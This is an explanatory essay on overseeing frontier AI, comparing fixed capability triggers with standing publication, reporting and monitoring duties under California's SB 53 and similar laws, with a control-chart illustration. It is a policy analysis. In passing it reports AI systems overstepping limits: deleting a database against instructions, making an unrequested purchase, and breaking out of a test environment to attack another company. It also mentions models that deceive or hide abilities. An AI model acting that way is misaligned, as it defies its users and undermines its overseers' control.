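# Overseeing frontier AI without fixed triggers: standing duties to publish, report and monitor

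## What does it mean to oversee AI without a fixed trigger?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A small number of companies build most of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Laws, the companies' own published policies, government testing bodies and outside researchers all play some part in overseeing that work. Since 2023, much of this oversight has relied on fixed triggers, which are conditions set in advance that call for a safeguard once a model meets them. The trigger is usually a dangerous capability, but it can also be an amount of computing power or a level of harm. Until a model meets the condition, the developer need do nothing more.

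Other oversight relies on standing duties, which apply continuously or on a schedule, whatever a company's latest tests showed. A company may have to publish its safety plan every year, report accidents or admit inspectors. Standing duties are attractive because nobody has to know in advance at what point AI becomes dangerous. But a published plan or a filed report doesn't prevent harm by itself, so somebody still has to read it and decide what to do.

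### The if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the conditional approach in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer published by the Carnegie Endowment. He calls the basic unit an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay deployment or further development until Y is ready.

Karnofsky's worked example of a capability that acts as a tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. He suggests that a substantial chance might mean one above 10 percent, and that the person might have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A developer whose model has this capability may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to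 get such advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone needs to run a copy, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can do neither should not deploy the model or even keep it.

Oversight then depends on finding out whether the model has the capability. The ideal experiment would give novices basic equipment and the model, tell them to make a weapon, and compare them with a control group that lacked the model. Nobody can run it, most obviously because it would involve real weapons. Testers instead use laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous pathogen or, far more cheaply, questions on chemistry and biology. The questions are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, but a good score is only weak evidence that a model could. Developers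 can leave a margin by applying the safeguards once tests suggest that the capability is near. Even so, Karnofsky expects that testers will probably never fully rule the capability out.

When he wrote, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had announced that they would produce something similar. The frameworks varied in strictness. OpenAI's called for halting deployment or development at particular risk scores, whereas Google DeepMind's listed critical capability levels and let the company choose safeguards case by case.

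A standing duty aimed at the same danger might instead require the developer to publish, each year, how it tests for weapons advice, and to tell a public authority about serious misuse. The duty would apply before the developer's models were of any use to a terrorist and continue afterwards, and a mistaken test result would not end it. But it would not change how secure the model weights are.

### Where a trigger can sit

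Almost every rule has conditions, but they apply to different things. A coverage threshold determines which developers or models a law applies to. An event threshold determines which occurrences a developer must report or disclose. A response trigger determines when an authority must or may intervene.

A law might require every AI developer with revenue above $500 million to publish a safety report each January. The revenue figure is a coverage threshold. The law has no event threshold, because the report is due even if nothing happened that year, and no response trigger, because no official has to act on the report. Requiring developers to report any fatal accident would add an event threshold. Letting an official shut down a model that threatens a catastrophe would add a response trigger.

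Real rules vary in the same way. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, required developers to give the federal government information about training runs, who held the model weights and the results of adversarial testing. The order initially covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for those trained primarily on genetic sequences (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*). Developers of models above these thresholds had to report even if the model had done nothing alarming.

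California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) adds an event threshold by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting tougher law* (2026) describes the bar for those reports as high. A response trigger is so far only a proposal. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom's administration recommended that officials be able to halt a model when strong evidence shows that it is about to cause a catastrophe or that people are in serious danger of losing control of it. The state has no such authority now and would need legislation to get it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report.

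Trigger independence is therefore a matter of degree. A law can work without a response trigger, and often without an event threshold, but it must still define who it applies to.

Oversight of this kind relies mainly on five instruments. Developers routinely publish their safety frameworks and test results. They report incidents to a public authority. Governments and independent evaluators look inside companies between releases, including at models the public has not seen. Whistleblower laws protect employees who pass on warnings. Research groups publicly track how fast AI capabilities and the resources behind them are growing. Of the five, incident reporting depends most on an event threshold. Public tracking often involves no legal duty, because outsiders can do much of it without anyone's permission.

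### From a call for visibility to SB 53

The case for standing duties is about as old as the case for if-then commitments. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by a group with members at universities, research institutes and AI companies, proposed three building blocks: safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and means of ensuring compliance. Reporting was meant to give regulators visibility, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and a regulator who does not understand the technology may regulate the wrong things. The paper listed voluntary and mandatory disclosure, audits and whistleblower protection as ways to get the information.

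They also defined frontier AI to include models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, without requiring proof, because many of the practices they wanted apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. They reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities and warned that premature government action could lead to bad rules that are hard to change, but suggested that governments could consider increasing their visibility into frontier AI development straight away.

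Kolt and colleagues worked out what such reporting might contain. Developers would tell governments about current and upcoming training runs. They would also share risk assessments, incidents and safeguards with governments, independent experts, and other developers that contributed their own reports. The proposal included near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, covered only tangible harms from systems already in use. Kolt and colleagues left it to the recipients of a report to decide what should follow from it.

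California's legislature first tried a more forceful bill, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It would have required the largest developers to submit to outside safety audits and build a "kill switch", and would have clarified their legal liability for harm, according to CalMatters. Both houses passed it over fierce industry opposition, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* quotes him calling the bill "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public". Newsom then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to prepare a report on how the state should proceed.

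The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which appeared that June and endorsed no bill. Its principles rest on "trust but verify", meaning that policymakers draw on companies' expertise while independent parties check their claims. The report argues for this partly from history, since tobacco companies suppressed independent research and energy companies documented the risks of climate change internally. It recommends public disclosure, third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection and reporting of adverse events. It keeps thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary tools" for deciding whom a policy covers.

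Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice by requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and by barring them from punishing whistleblowers. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that legislators had dropped the third-party audits of SB 1047. That weakened the "verify" half of the slogan. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement has to rely on press reports, tips from insiders and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. It also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough."

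### The evidence dilemma

The legislature settled for disclosure mostly because the stronger bill it had already passed was vetoed. There is also an argument of principle for disclosure, which Bommasani and colleagues take from the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a survey by 96 experts. Policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, on little evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities may leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk at all.

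*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026), presents SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma. The law lets companies design their own risk management but makes them disclose the evidence behind it, and it gives government bodies some power to verify what the companies say. Legislators do not have to choose a safeguard that may be obsolete in two years while they collect the information needed to choose a better one.

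I would not put this higher than easing, were the choice of word mine alone, and the Carnegie authors do not either.

Disclosure protects legislators against acting too early on a mistaken idea, but it protects them against acting too late only if the evidence arrives and somebody uses it before the harm occurs. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that in the year after SB 53 passed, models exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to external databases. They call the law a critical first step and say that California still needs stronger evaluation and enough information about serious incidents.

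### What legislators have adopted

Standing duties have done better in legislatures than conditional commitments. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Illinois bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5. These laws leave developers to decide which safeguards each capability requires.

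Some people in AI safety debated the political support for conditional regulation in the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's February 2026 essay on Anthropic's decision to rewrite its if-then policy. One critic argued that conditional regulation had attracted much less support than direct regulation or computing-power thresholds, which need no elaborate testing. A defender of the earlier policies conceded that their promise had depended on governments turning them into law, which was now extremely unlikely, and that Anthropic was relying on transparency instead. Karnofsky disagreed with the critic and said he had seen more momentum behind evaluations and if-then commitments than behind attempts to slow AI down directly.

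The legislative record supports only part of the critics' claim. By "direct regulation", the critics meant measures that would immediately constrain companies, such as limits on the computing power used in training. The three state laws impose no such limits, but they do create a duty to disclose. Conditional commitments still have a role under that duty, because SB 53 holds companies to their own published commitments, as Americans for Responsible Innovation acknowledges. An if-then rule therefore gains some legal force when a company writes it into its framework, though the company chooses the rule's terms and may later revise them.

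The best argument for if-then commitments is that they limit the cost of safeguards. In the weapons example, only models with the dangerous capability need the expensive safeguards, so people who expect that capability next year and people who never expect it can accept the same rule. Karnofsky recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he also hoped a company that had publicly tied its progress to a safeguard would hurry to build it.

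Standing duties exempt developers by cruder criteria than capability, such as revenue. NPR Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances as advocates say it's only the first step* (2026) reports that the Illinois bill applied only to developers with revenue above $500 million, even though a lobbyist for small AI companies complained while it was before the Senate that its audits would be expensive for startups with few or no lawyers. A revenue threshold protects small firms, but it also exempts a small firm with a dangerous model and burdens a large firm whose models are harmless, which a well-tested capability condition would not.

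Governments can combine standing duties with fixed triggers. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues call for more transparency now about the automation of AI research. If slowing down becomes necessary, they recommend that governments specify thresholds at which that automation is likely to pose severe risks, and then push companies to move resources away from the riskiest work. Someone would still have to find those thresholds. In his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky acknowledged that thresholds may not suit some risks, because those that build up over many smaller incidents may be too hard to anticipate, and people may handle them best by noticing risky dynamics and reacting to them.

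## Why might a fixed trigger miss a danger that builds up gradually?

Some AI dangers, such as weapons advice, depend mostly on the information a model can provide, but others depend as much on how people use the model. An AI agent that occasionally fails to follow an instruction is a nuisance in a test environment. The same fault could do great damage in a hospital that let the agent change prescriptions without approval and no longer employed anyone who could do the work instead. By then the agent would have more autonomy, more access to important systems and more people relying on it, and it might also be more capable.

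In a diffuse critical period, danger accumulates in small steps across many organizations, systems and decisions, and no single step clearly marks the start of a crisis. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the field, makes a related distinction between "decisive" and "accumulative" systemic risks, and counts the concentration of power, mass unemployment and enfeeblement among the accumulative ones. It is hard to name the day when a safeguard against any of these should switch on.

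### Several things growing at once

Researchers have developed this argument most fully for loss of control, where people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) call it a "creeping problem", because it may be hard to say when control was lost, especially in advance. They mention an AI system that deleted an entire database after its user told it not to modify the code, and an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user asked it only to find the cheapest option. They class both as deviations, which are easy to contain and fall short of loss of control. Some deviations, however, may be early signs of something worse.

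They focus on three things outside the model: where and why people deploy it, how it can affect the world, and what it is allowed to do. They expect economic and strategic pressure to widen all three. Society may eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough capability and access to cause loss of control once something sets it off. The cause might be misalignment, where a system pursues goals its developers did not intend, or an ordinary malfunction.

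A capability threshold might miss a danger that builds up gradually. Stix and colleagues point out that such thresholds usually treat one capability at a time and do not assess the combined effect of moderate levels of different capabilities. Researchers also disagree about which capabilities matter for loss of control and how much of each would be dangerous. However, the argument from Stix and colleagues is theoretical, and they do not estimate how likely any particular scenario is.

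Setting separate triggers for capability, autonomy, access and reliance fails badly only if these factors reinforce one another. Suppose, for illustration, that danger is proportional to the four multiplied together, and that a regulator sets a trigger for each at twice today's level. If all four grow by half, none reaches its trigger, yet the danger is about five times as great (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 5.1). If danger depended on the four added together, it would grow only by half. Reinforcement seems plausible for capability and access, since even a brilliant hacker can't break into a computer without a connection to it, but nobody has measured how strong the effect is.

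One remedy is to set the trigger on a combined measure. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that capabilities alone don't fully describe risk, and that thresholds should also account for the environment and the resulting harm. It proposes Bayesian networks, statistical models of how the probabilities of connected events depend on each other. This answers part of the objection but requires much more information. A developer can test its own model but cannot easily find out how much banks and hospitals have also come to rely on its competitors' models.

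### Ambiguous tests and movable lines

Even a threshold for a single capability can be hard to apply. Anthropic (2026), explaining the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, wrote that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low or that it was high. An extensive laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

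Anthropic turned on its stricter safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says that more than nine months later the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that companies would cross early enough to avoid imposing significant risk, but late enough for a campaign for global action to have a realistic chance. The trigger did get Anthropic to adopt the safeguards, but it did not produce the agreement among companies and governments that Anthropic had hoped for.

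The problem is likely to get worse as models improve. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes how METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, tried to write AI research tasks that would take an expert eight hours. The models of the time did roughly as well as the experts did in their first two hours. When models succeed even at tasks that took months to design, evaluators have difficulty finding a failure that would show the models are safe. Painter suggests that developers might have to base some conditions on how people use the models or on incident reports.

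Vague wording also leaves room to dispute whether a threshold has been crossed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 25 percent for quantifying its thresholds. One threshold for AI research was fairly precise, though Anthropic had not said how it would measure it, and the others had no numbers. The weapons threshold, for example, concerned the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, so evaluators who agreed on every test result could still disagree about whether the help was significant.

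A company also has more reason to reconsider a threshold when it is about to reach that threshold. Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of reaching the next set of capabilities within two years. People generally took the old policy to require security against state-backed attackers at that point. He thought the company could not achieve this in time without pausing or nearly pausing, potentially for years, and he felt that this put distorting pressure on its risk assessments. Anthropic rewrote the policy before the requirement took effect.

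Opinions differ on whether that was a failure. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic's essay, objects that the company abandoned many commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, judges it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that the company would not follow in practice, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse. On either view, a voluntary limit offered little protection once it became burdensome to keep. A smaller revision in April was more benign. Anthropic (2026) clarified its threshold for AI research after readers found the wording unclear, and said that the substance had not changed significantly.

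OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves AI has drawn a different complaint, that it is unclear and would be met too late. One of its two conditions is that AI progress is five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months. If "several" means six, the company would have made two and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace before the condition was met. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* estimates roughly three years, and objects that OpenAI proposes to time generation-to-generation improvement without defining it. The essay also objects to the company policing its own threshold, but it still recommends a fixed trigger. Developers would halt when models could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person two months, and an independent body would decide whether models had reached that point.

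### Retroactive if-then commitments

Some advocates of a pause in AI development have proposed "retroactive if-then commitments". They ask companies to do now what they would have promised if they had written commitments several years ago. A commitment written in 2020 might have called for a pause if an AI system showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behavior, or pretended to share its developers' aims. The advocates argue that models have since done these things or come close, so companies should pause until safety researchers at least agree on what safeguards are needed and the companies have put them in place.

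People tend to compare a new model with the one before it, which it usually resembles, and each worrying result makes the next less surprising. Someone who compares the new model with what they would have tolerated in 2020 sees how much the gradual changes have added up.

It is much weaker as an argument for pausing. The advocates choose the condition after learning that models have met it. A cautious person in 2020 might have chosen a different condition, such as evidence of actual harm or of deception outside a laboratory test. Researchers have also learned more since then, and a promise made with less knowledge is not necessarily wiser than a decision made today. Karnofsky argues more generally that a rigid commitment helps only if its author anticipated the future well enough, and otherwise makes it harder to do the right thing.

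The advocates reply that developers should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, whether or not models definitely reached the milestones. That may be a sensible policy, but it no longer relies on a line set in advance. The example also doesn't show that fixed triggers fail, because no company had adopted the imaginary commitment of 2020. The example is at least as good a reason to write conditions down early and date them, so that later readers can see what people once considered alarming.

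### The case for a clear line

Some dangers do arrive abruptly. A company publishes a model's weights on a particular day and cannot take them back. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, write that the risks could largely stem from a small number of high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. If they are right, those decisions are the obvious place for a check, and waiting for a trend would be foolish. Even a slow build-up may end suddenly. In Stix and colleagues' account, a single malfunction can set off a disaster that years of small decisions made possible.

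A clear line is also easier to enforce. Koessler and colleagues argue that limits on acceptable risk help prevent motivated reasoning and ensure that somebody acts on risk estimates. Older industries have such limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. They use judgment in the wide range between.

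AI has no comparable way of estimating risk. Koessler and colleagues say current estimates are highly unreliable and warn that risk limits could encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. They recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and use risk limits to help set those thresholds.

Some evidence suggests that lines change what companies do. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, better than they would have without the policy. The policy gave the many departments involved a common goal despite their different priorities. This account comes from someone who helped run the policy, and he is unsure whether the result justified the effort. He also says that the urgency disappeared at the next level, where the goals were daunting and abstract. A line seems to motivate people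 best when they can see how to meet it.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes thresholds that all developers could share. It would set thresholds for misuse according to expected harm. It offers a minimum threshold for cyberattacks, though with important uncertainties about the numbers. For biological risk, it says that experts' estimates of how much AI helps at each stage, a key input, are still missing. Its threshold for automated AI research depends on how much AI progress speeds up, so it could respond to a gradual acceleration. This suggests that many existing triggers are weak partly because of what they measure.

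### How to detect a small, lasting change

Factories have long had to distinguish a machine that is slowly going wrong from one whose output is varying as usual. In statistical process control, engineers take regular measurements and plot them on a chart. The simplest Shewhart chart signals an alarm when one reading is more than three standard deviations (a measure of how much readings ordinarily vary) from the normal average. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations instead.

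To detect an increase, engineers first express each reading xᵢ as its distance from the normal average μ₀, in standard deviations σ₀:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − μ₀) / σ₀

They then update a running total, which starts at zero:

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k)

The chart gives an alarm when the total, C, exceeds a limit, h. The allowance, k, stops ordinary variation from piling up, and engineers usually set it at half the size of the shift they want to catch. The total can't fall below zero, so a run of low readings can't offset a later rise. A second total tracks decreases in the same way.

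*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an open textbook, works through fifteen simulated readings. The normal average is 50 and the standard deviation is 5, but after the seventh reading the average rises to about 56.5. A rule applied to each reading separately, with an alarm above 65, misses this rise because the highest reading is 60.7.

The CUSUM, with k = 0.5 and h = 5, is 0.14 after the seventh reading. The eighth reading is 1.95 standard deviations above normal, so the total becomes 0.14 + 1.95 − 0.5 = 1.59. The next three readings raise it to 2.99, 4.35 and 4.98, and the twelfth raises it to 5.91, which is above h and sets off the alarm. The twelfth reading is the fifth after the change, and none of those five was remarkable by itself.

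One set of numbers could be lucky, so statisticians compare charts by their average run length, the number of readings that each takes on average to give an alarm. The textbook gives these figures:

| Lasting shift in the average, in standard deviations | Single-reading rule | CUSUM |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
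| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The CUSUM needs about 10 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while the single-reading rule needs about 44. For a shift of three, the single-reading rule is slightly faster. In a similar table in *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, from the statistical software maker JMP, the single-reading rule becomes faster at about 2.5. Factories often run both charts together, which is sensible when they don't know whether trouble will come slowly or all at once. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, adds that a CUSUM tuned for small shifts reacts slowly to large ones, so its designer still needs some idea of what to look for.

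These figures are for an average that shifts once and stays at its new level, and they would be different for a steady drift. But Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, says the chart's primary use is to detect a gradual shift or trend.

The example illustrates how evidence can accumulate, not how quickly anyone would notice a danger from AI. The textbook calculations assume a known normal average, a known spread and the same measurement each time, and AI lacks most of these. Developers release models irregularly and replace tests that have become too easy. They also want capability to rise, so a chart of capability would give alarms constantly. It would be better to chart something that should stay flat, such as how often agents exceed their permissions per million tasks. Whoever kept the chart would have to avoid recalculating the normal rate from recent data, or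 a slow deterioration would come to be counted as normal.

The readings must also be honest. If the true average rises by one standard deviation but a developer understates every later reading by half a standard deviation, the chart shows only half the rise. The average wait for an alarm then grows from about 10 readings to 38. With monthly reports, that means more than three years instead of less than one.

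The CUSUM still needs a threshold, h, which someone has to choose. A lower h gives earlier warnings but also more false alarms. Someone must also decide what happens after an alarm. Some automated factories adjust the machine immediately, while others usually stop the process until staff have corrected it. An alarm with legal consequences would still be a response trigger, but it would depend on the accumulated record.

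Engineers can also make the chart more sensitive after a known problem. When they restart a process, they sometimes begin the total at half of h, which cuts the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.35. False alarms become only slightly more frequent, from one every 465 readings to one every 430. An AI regulator could similarly require less new evidence before investigating a developer that recently had a serious incident.

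### How much can change before anyone acts?

An early alarm is useful only if people respond in time. The detection delay is the time between when the level of danger changes and when someone able to act recognizes the change. If oversight relies on periodic reports, this delay includes the wait for the next report and the time officials take to review it. They then need more time to decide what to do.

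Anthropic says it will publish a Risk Report, an assessment of the overall risk from its models, every three to six months. Suppose, using invented times for review and decision, that a danger begins to grow just after one report and the next comes three months later. If officials take two months to review that report and one month to decide, the delay is six months. If the next report comes after six months, and review and decision take three months each, the delay is a year.

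Suppose also that some measured capability doubles every four months. Over a delay of T months, it would grow by a factor of 2^(T/4), which is about 2.8 in six months and 8 in a year. Published doubling times vary with the measure and the period. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* assumes that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.5 months, which would make the factors about 3.3 and 10.8. If the doubling took eight months, they would be about 1.7 and 2.8.

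This calculation is also only an illustration and does not measure the level of AI risk. An eightfold increase in a measured capability might add little danger if companies gave their agents no new access, or a great deal if they gave them much more.

More frequent reports would help only up to a point. If the slower developer reported every month and officials still needed six months to review and decide, the growth would fall from 8 times to about 3.4 times. Instant reporting would still leave it at 2.8 times. A fixed trigger can shorten the decision because people have already agreed on the response, but this saves little time if they then spend months arguing about whether the model has met the condition.

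Regulators can allow for delay by setting the trigger below the dangerous level. If the measured quantity doubles every four months, the trigger would have to be set at one-eighth of the dangerous level to allow for a total delay of a year, or at about 35 percent to allow for six months. Regulators need to know roughly where the dangerous level is to work out this margin. If they don't, they can still shorten the delay.

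## What must AI developers publish as a matter of routine?

Since January 1, 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans, even if nothing has gone wrong and no model has shown a dangerous capability. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) calls the plan a frontier AI framework. Any developer that has trained a frontier model and earns enough to count as "large" must write one, post it prominently on its website and follow it.

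The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

1. using national and international standards and the industry's accepted best practices;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying safeguards according to the results of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
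5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new public report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself internally so that staff carry out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

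A threshold with a safeguard attached is an if-then commitment, so this standing duty still includes fixed triggers. But the developer decides where each threshold lies, how to test for it and which safeguard follows. On most subjects, it only has to describe its approach. A developer that hardly uses outside evaluators can apparently comply by saying so. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes third-party auditing under SB 53 as optional.

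### What a developer publishes, and when

SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days after the change. A developer could apparently loosen a rule on March 1, release a model under the looser rule on March 10 and tell the public why on March 31. The law sets no standard for the justification and gives no official the power to reject it.

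By the time a developer deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must also publish a transparency report. Smaller frontier developers need only give basic facts, such as the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of third-party evaluators and any other steps they took to follow the framework. They can put all this in a system card, the technical document that companies usually publish alongside a model.

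"Deploy" here means making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company that keeps a powerful model for its own staff therefore does not have to publish a report on it, although it must send the state confidential summaries of any risk assessments. This gap mattered in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The public did not have access to one of the models, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

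Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the material itself, and keep the full text for five years.

SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making statements that materially mislead people about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban doesn't apply to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances.

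A large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a banned statement or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state Attorney General can sue to collect it. Since a developer counts as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, so it doesn't apply to a smaller company that fails to publish its basic transparency report.

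### Rules that companies write for themselves

SB 53 makes a company's safety rules enforceable and adds few of its own. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) tells the staff of AI companies that the commitments in a framework are legally binding.

Suppose one company promises that outside chemists will test every new model for weapons advice, while a competitor promises only to consider outside testing where appropriate. If neither arranges a test, the Attorney General could seek a penalty from the first company for breaking its promise, but would struggle to show that the competitor had broken one. The more cautious company therefore faces more legal risk, and its lawyers might advise it to make a vaguer promise next time. Tyler Johnston, founder of a watchdog group called the Midas Project, says the law sets a low minimum standard, since a company need only adopt a safety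 plan of its choice and be honest about it.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes an early dispute over the law that centered on vague wording. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. At that level, OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

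OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said it needed those safeguards only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model. It said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the original wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

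OpenAI may well have complied if it only clarified its rule, but if it changed the rule, it may have released the model in breach of the version that applied at the time. SB 53 lets a company write its own rule and interpret it first, but someone else has to challenge that interpretation. The Midas Project could challenge OpenAI's only because the rule was public.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

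Other governments have adopted much the same duties. CSIS compared nine sets of rules, including voluntary commitments and bills that never became law, and found that all of them called for a safety framework, some form of publication, risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is the closest to SB 53, partly because Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments brought it nearer to the California text (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). Phillips-Robins and Singer call the remaining differences "minor but meaningful" (2026, *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*). Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the law as the third in what looks like a deliberately coordinated set.

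| | Framework | Duty for each model | Outside checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Public; yearly review; material changes and reasons within 30 days | Public report by the time of deployment, with summaries of risk assessments and results | Optional; the developer discloses how far outsiders took part | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California, but more detailed | Public report by the time of deployment, with more disclosure from large developers | Optional; the developer discloses whether it used them | In force from January 1, 2027 |
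| Illinois, SB 315 | Public, with regular updates | Assess the model's risks and reduce them | Compulsory independent audit of safety practices | Signed July 6, 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Goes to the European AI Office; the public may see a summary | Report to the AI Office before the model goes on the market | Independent evaluation, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" | Signatories expected to comply since August 2025; enforcement due from August 2026 |

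In New York, a large developer may have to pay up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to the National Law Review. Large developers must also register with the state by January 1, 2027, and renew their disclosure statement at least every two years. A developer that fails to file the statement, or includes false information in it, may have to pay $1,000 a day. New York's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, before the law took effect.

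The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI explains how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Meta declined, so it must show its compliance with the Act another way. The Code is more demanding than SB 53 about how developers test their models. For example, it recommends that evaluators get at least twenty business days with a model before release, while SB 53 leaves this to the developer. The Code also covers harmful manipulation, which is not among SB 53's catastrophic risks. Its model reports are mainly for officials, who can see material that a company would never post on a website, whereas in California the public and the state start from the same published summary.

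### Comparing one version with the next

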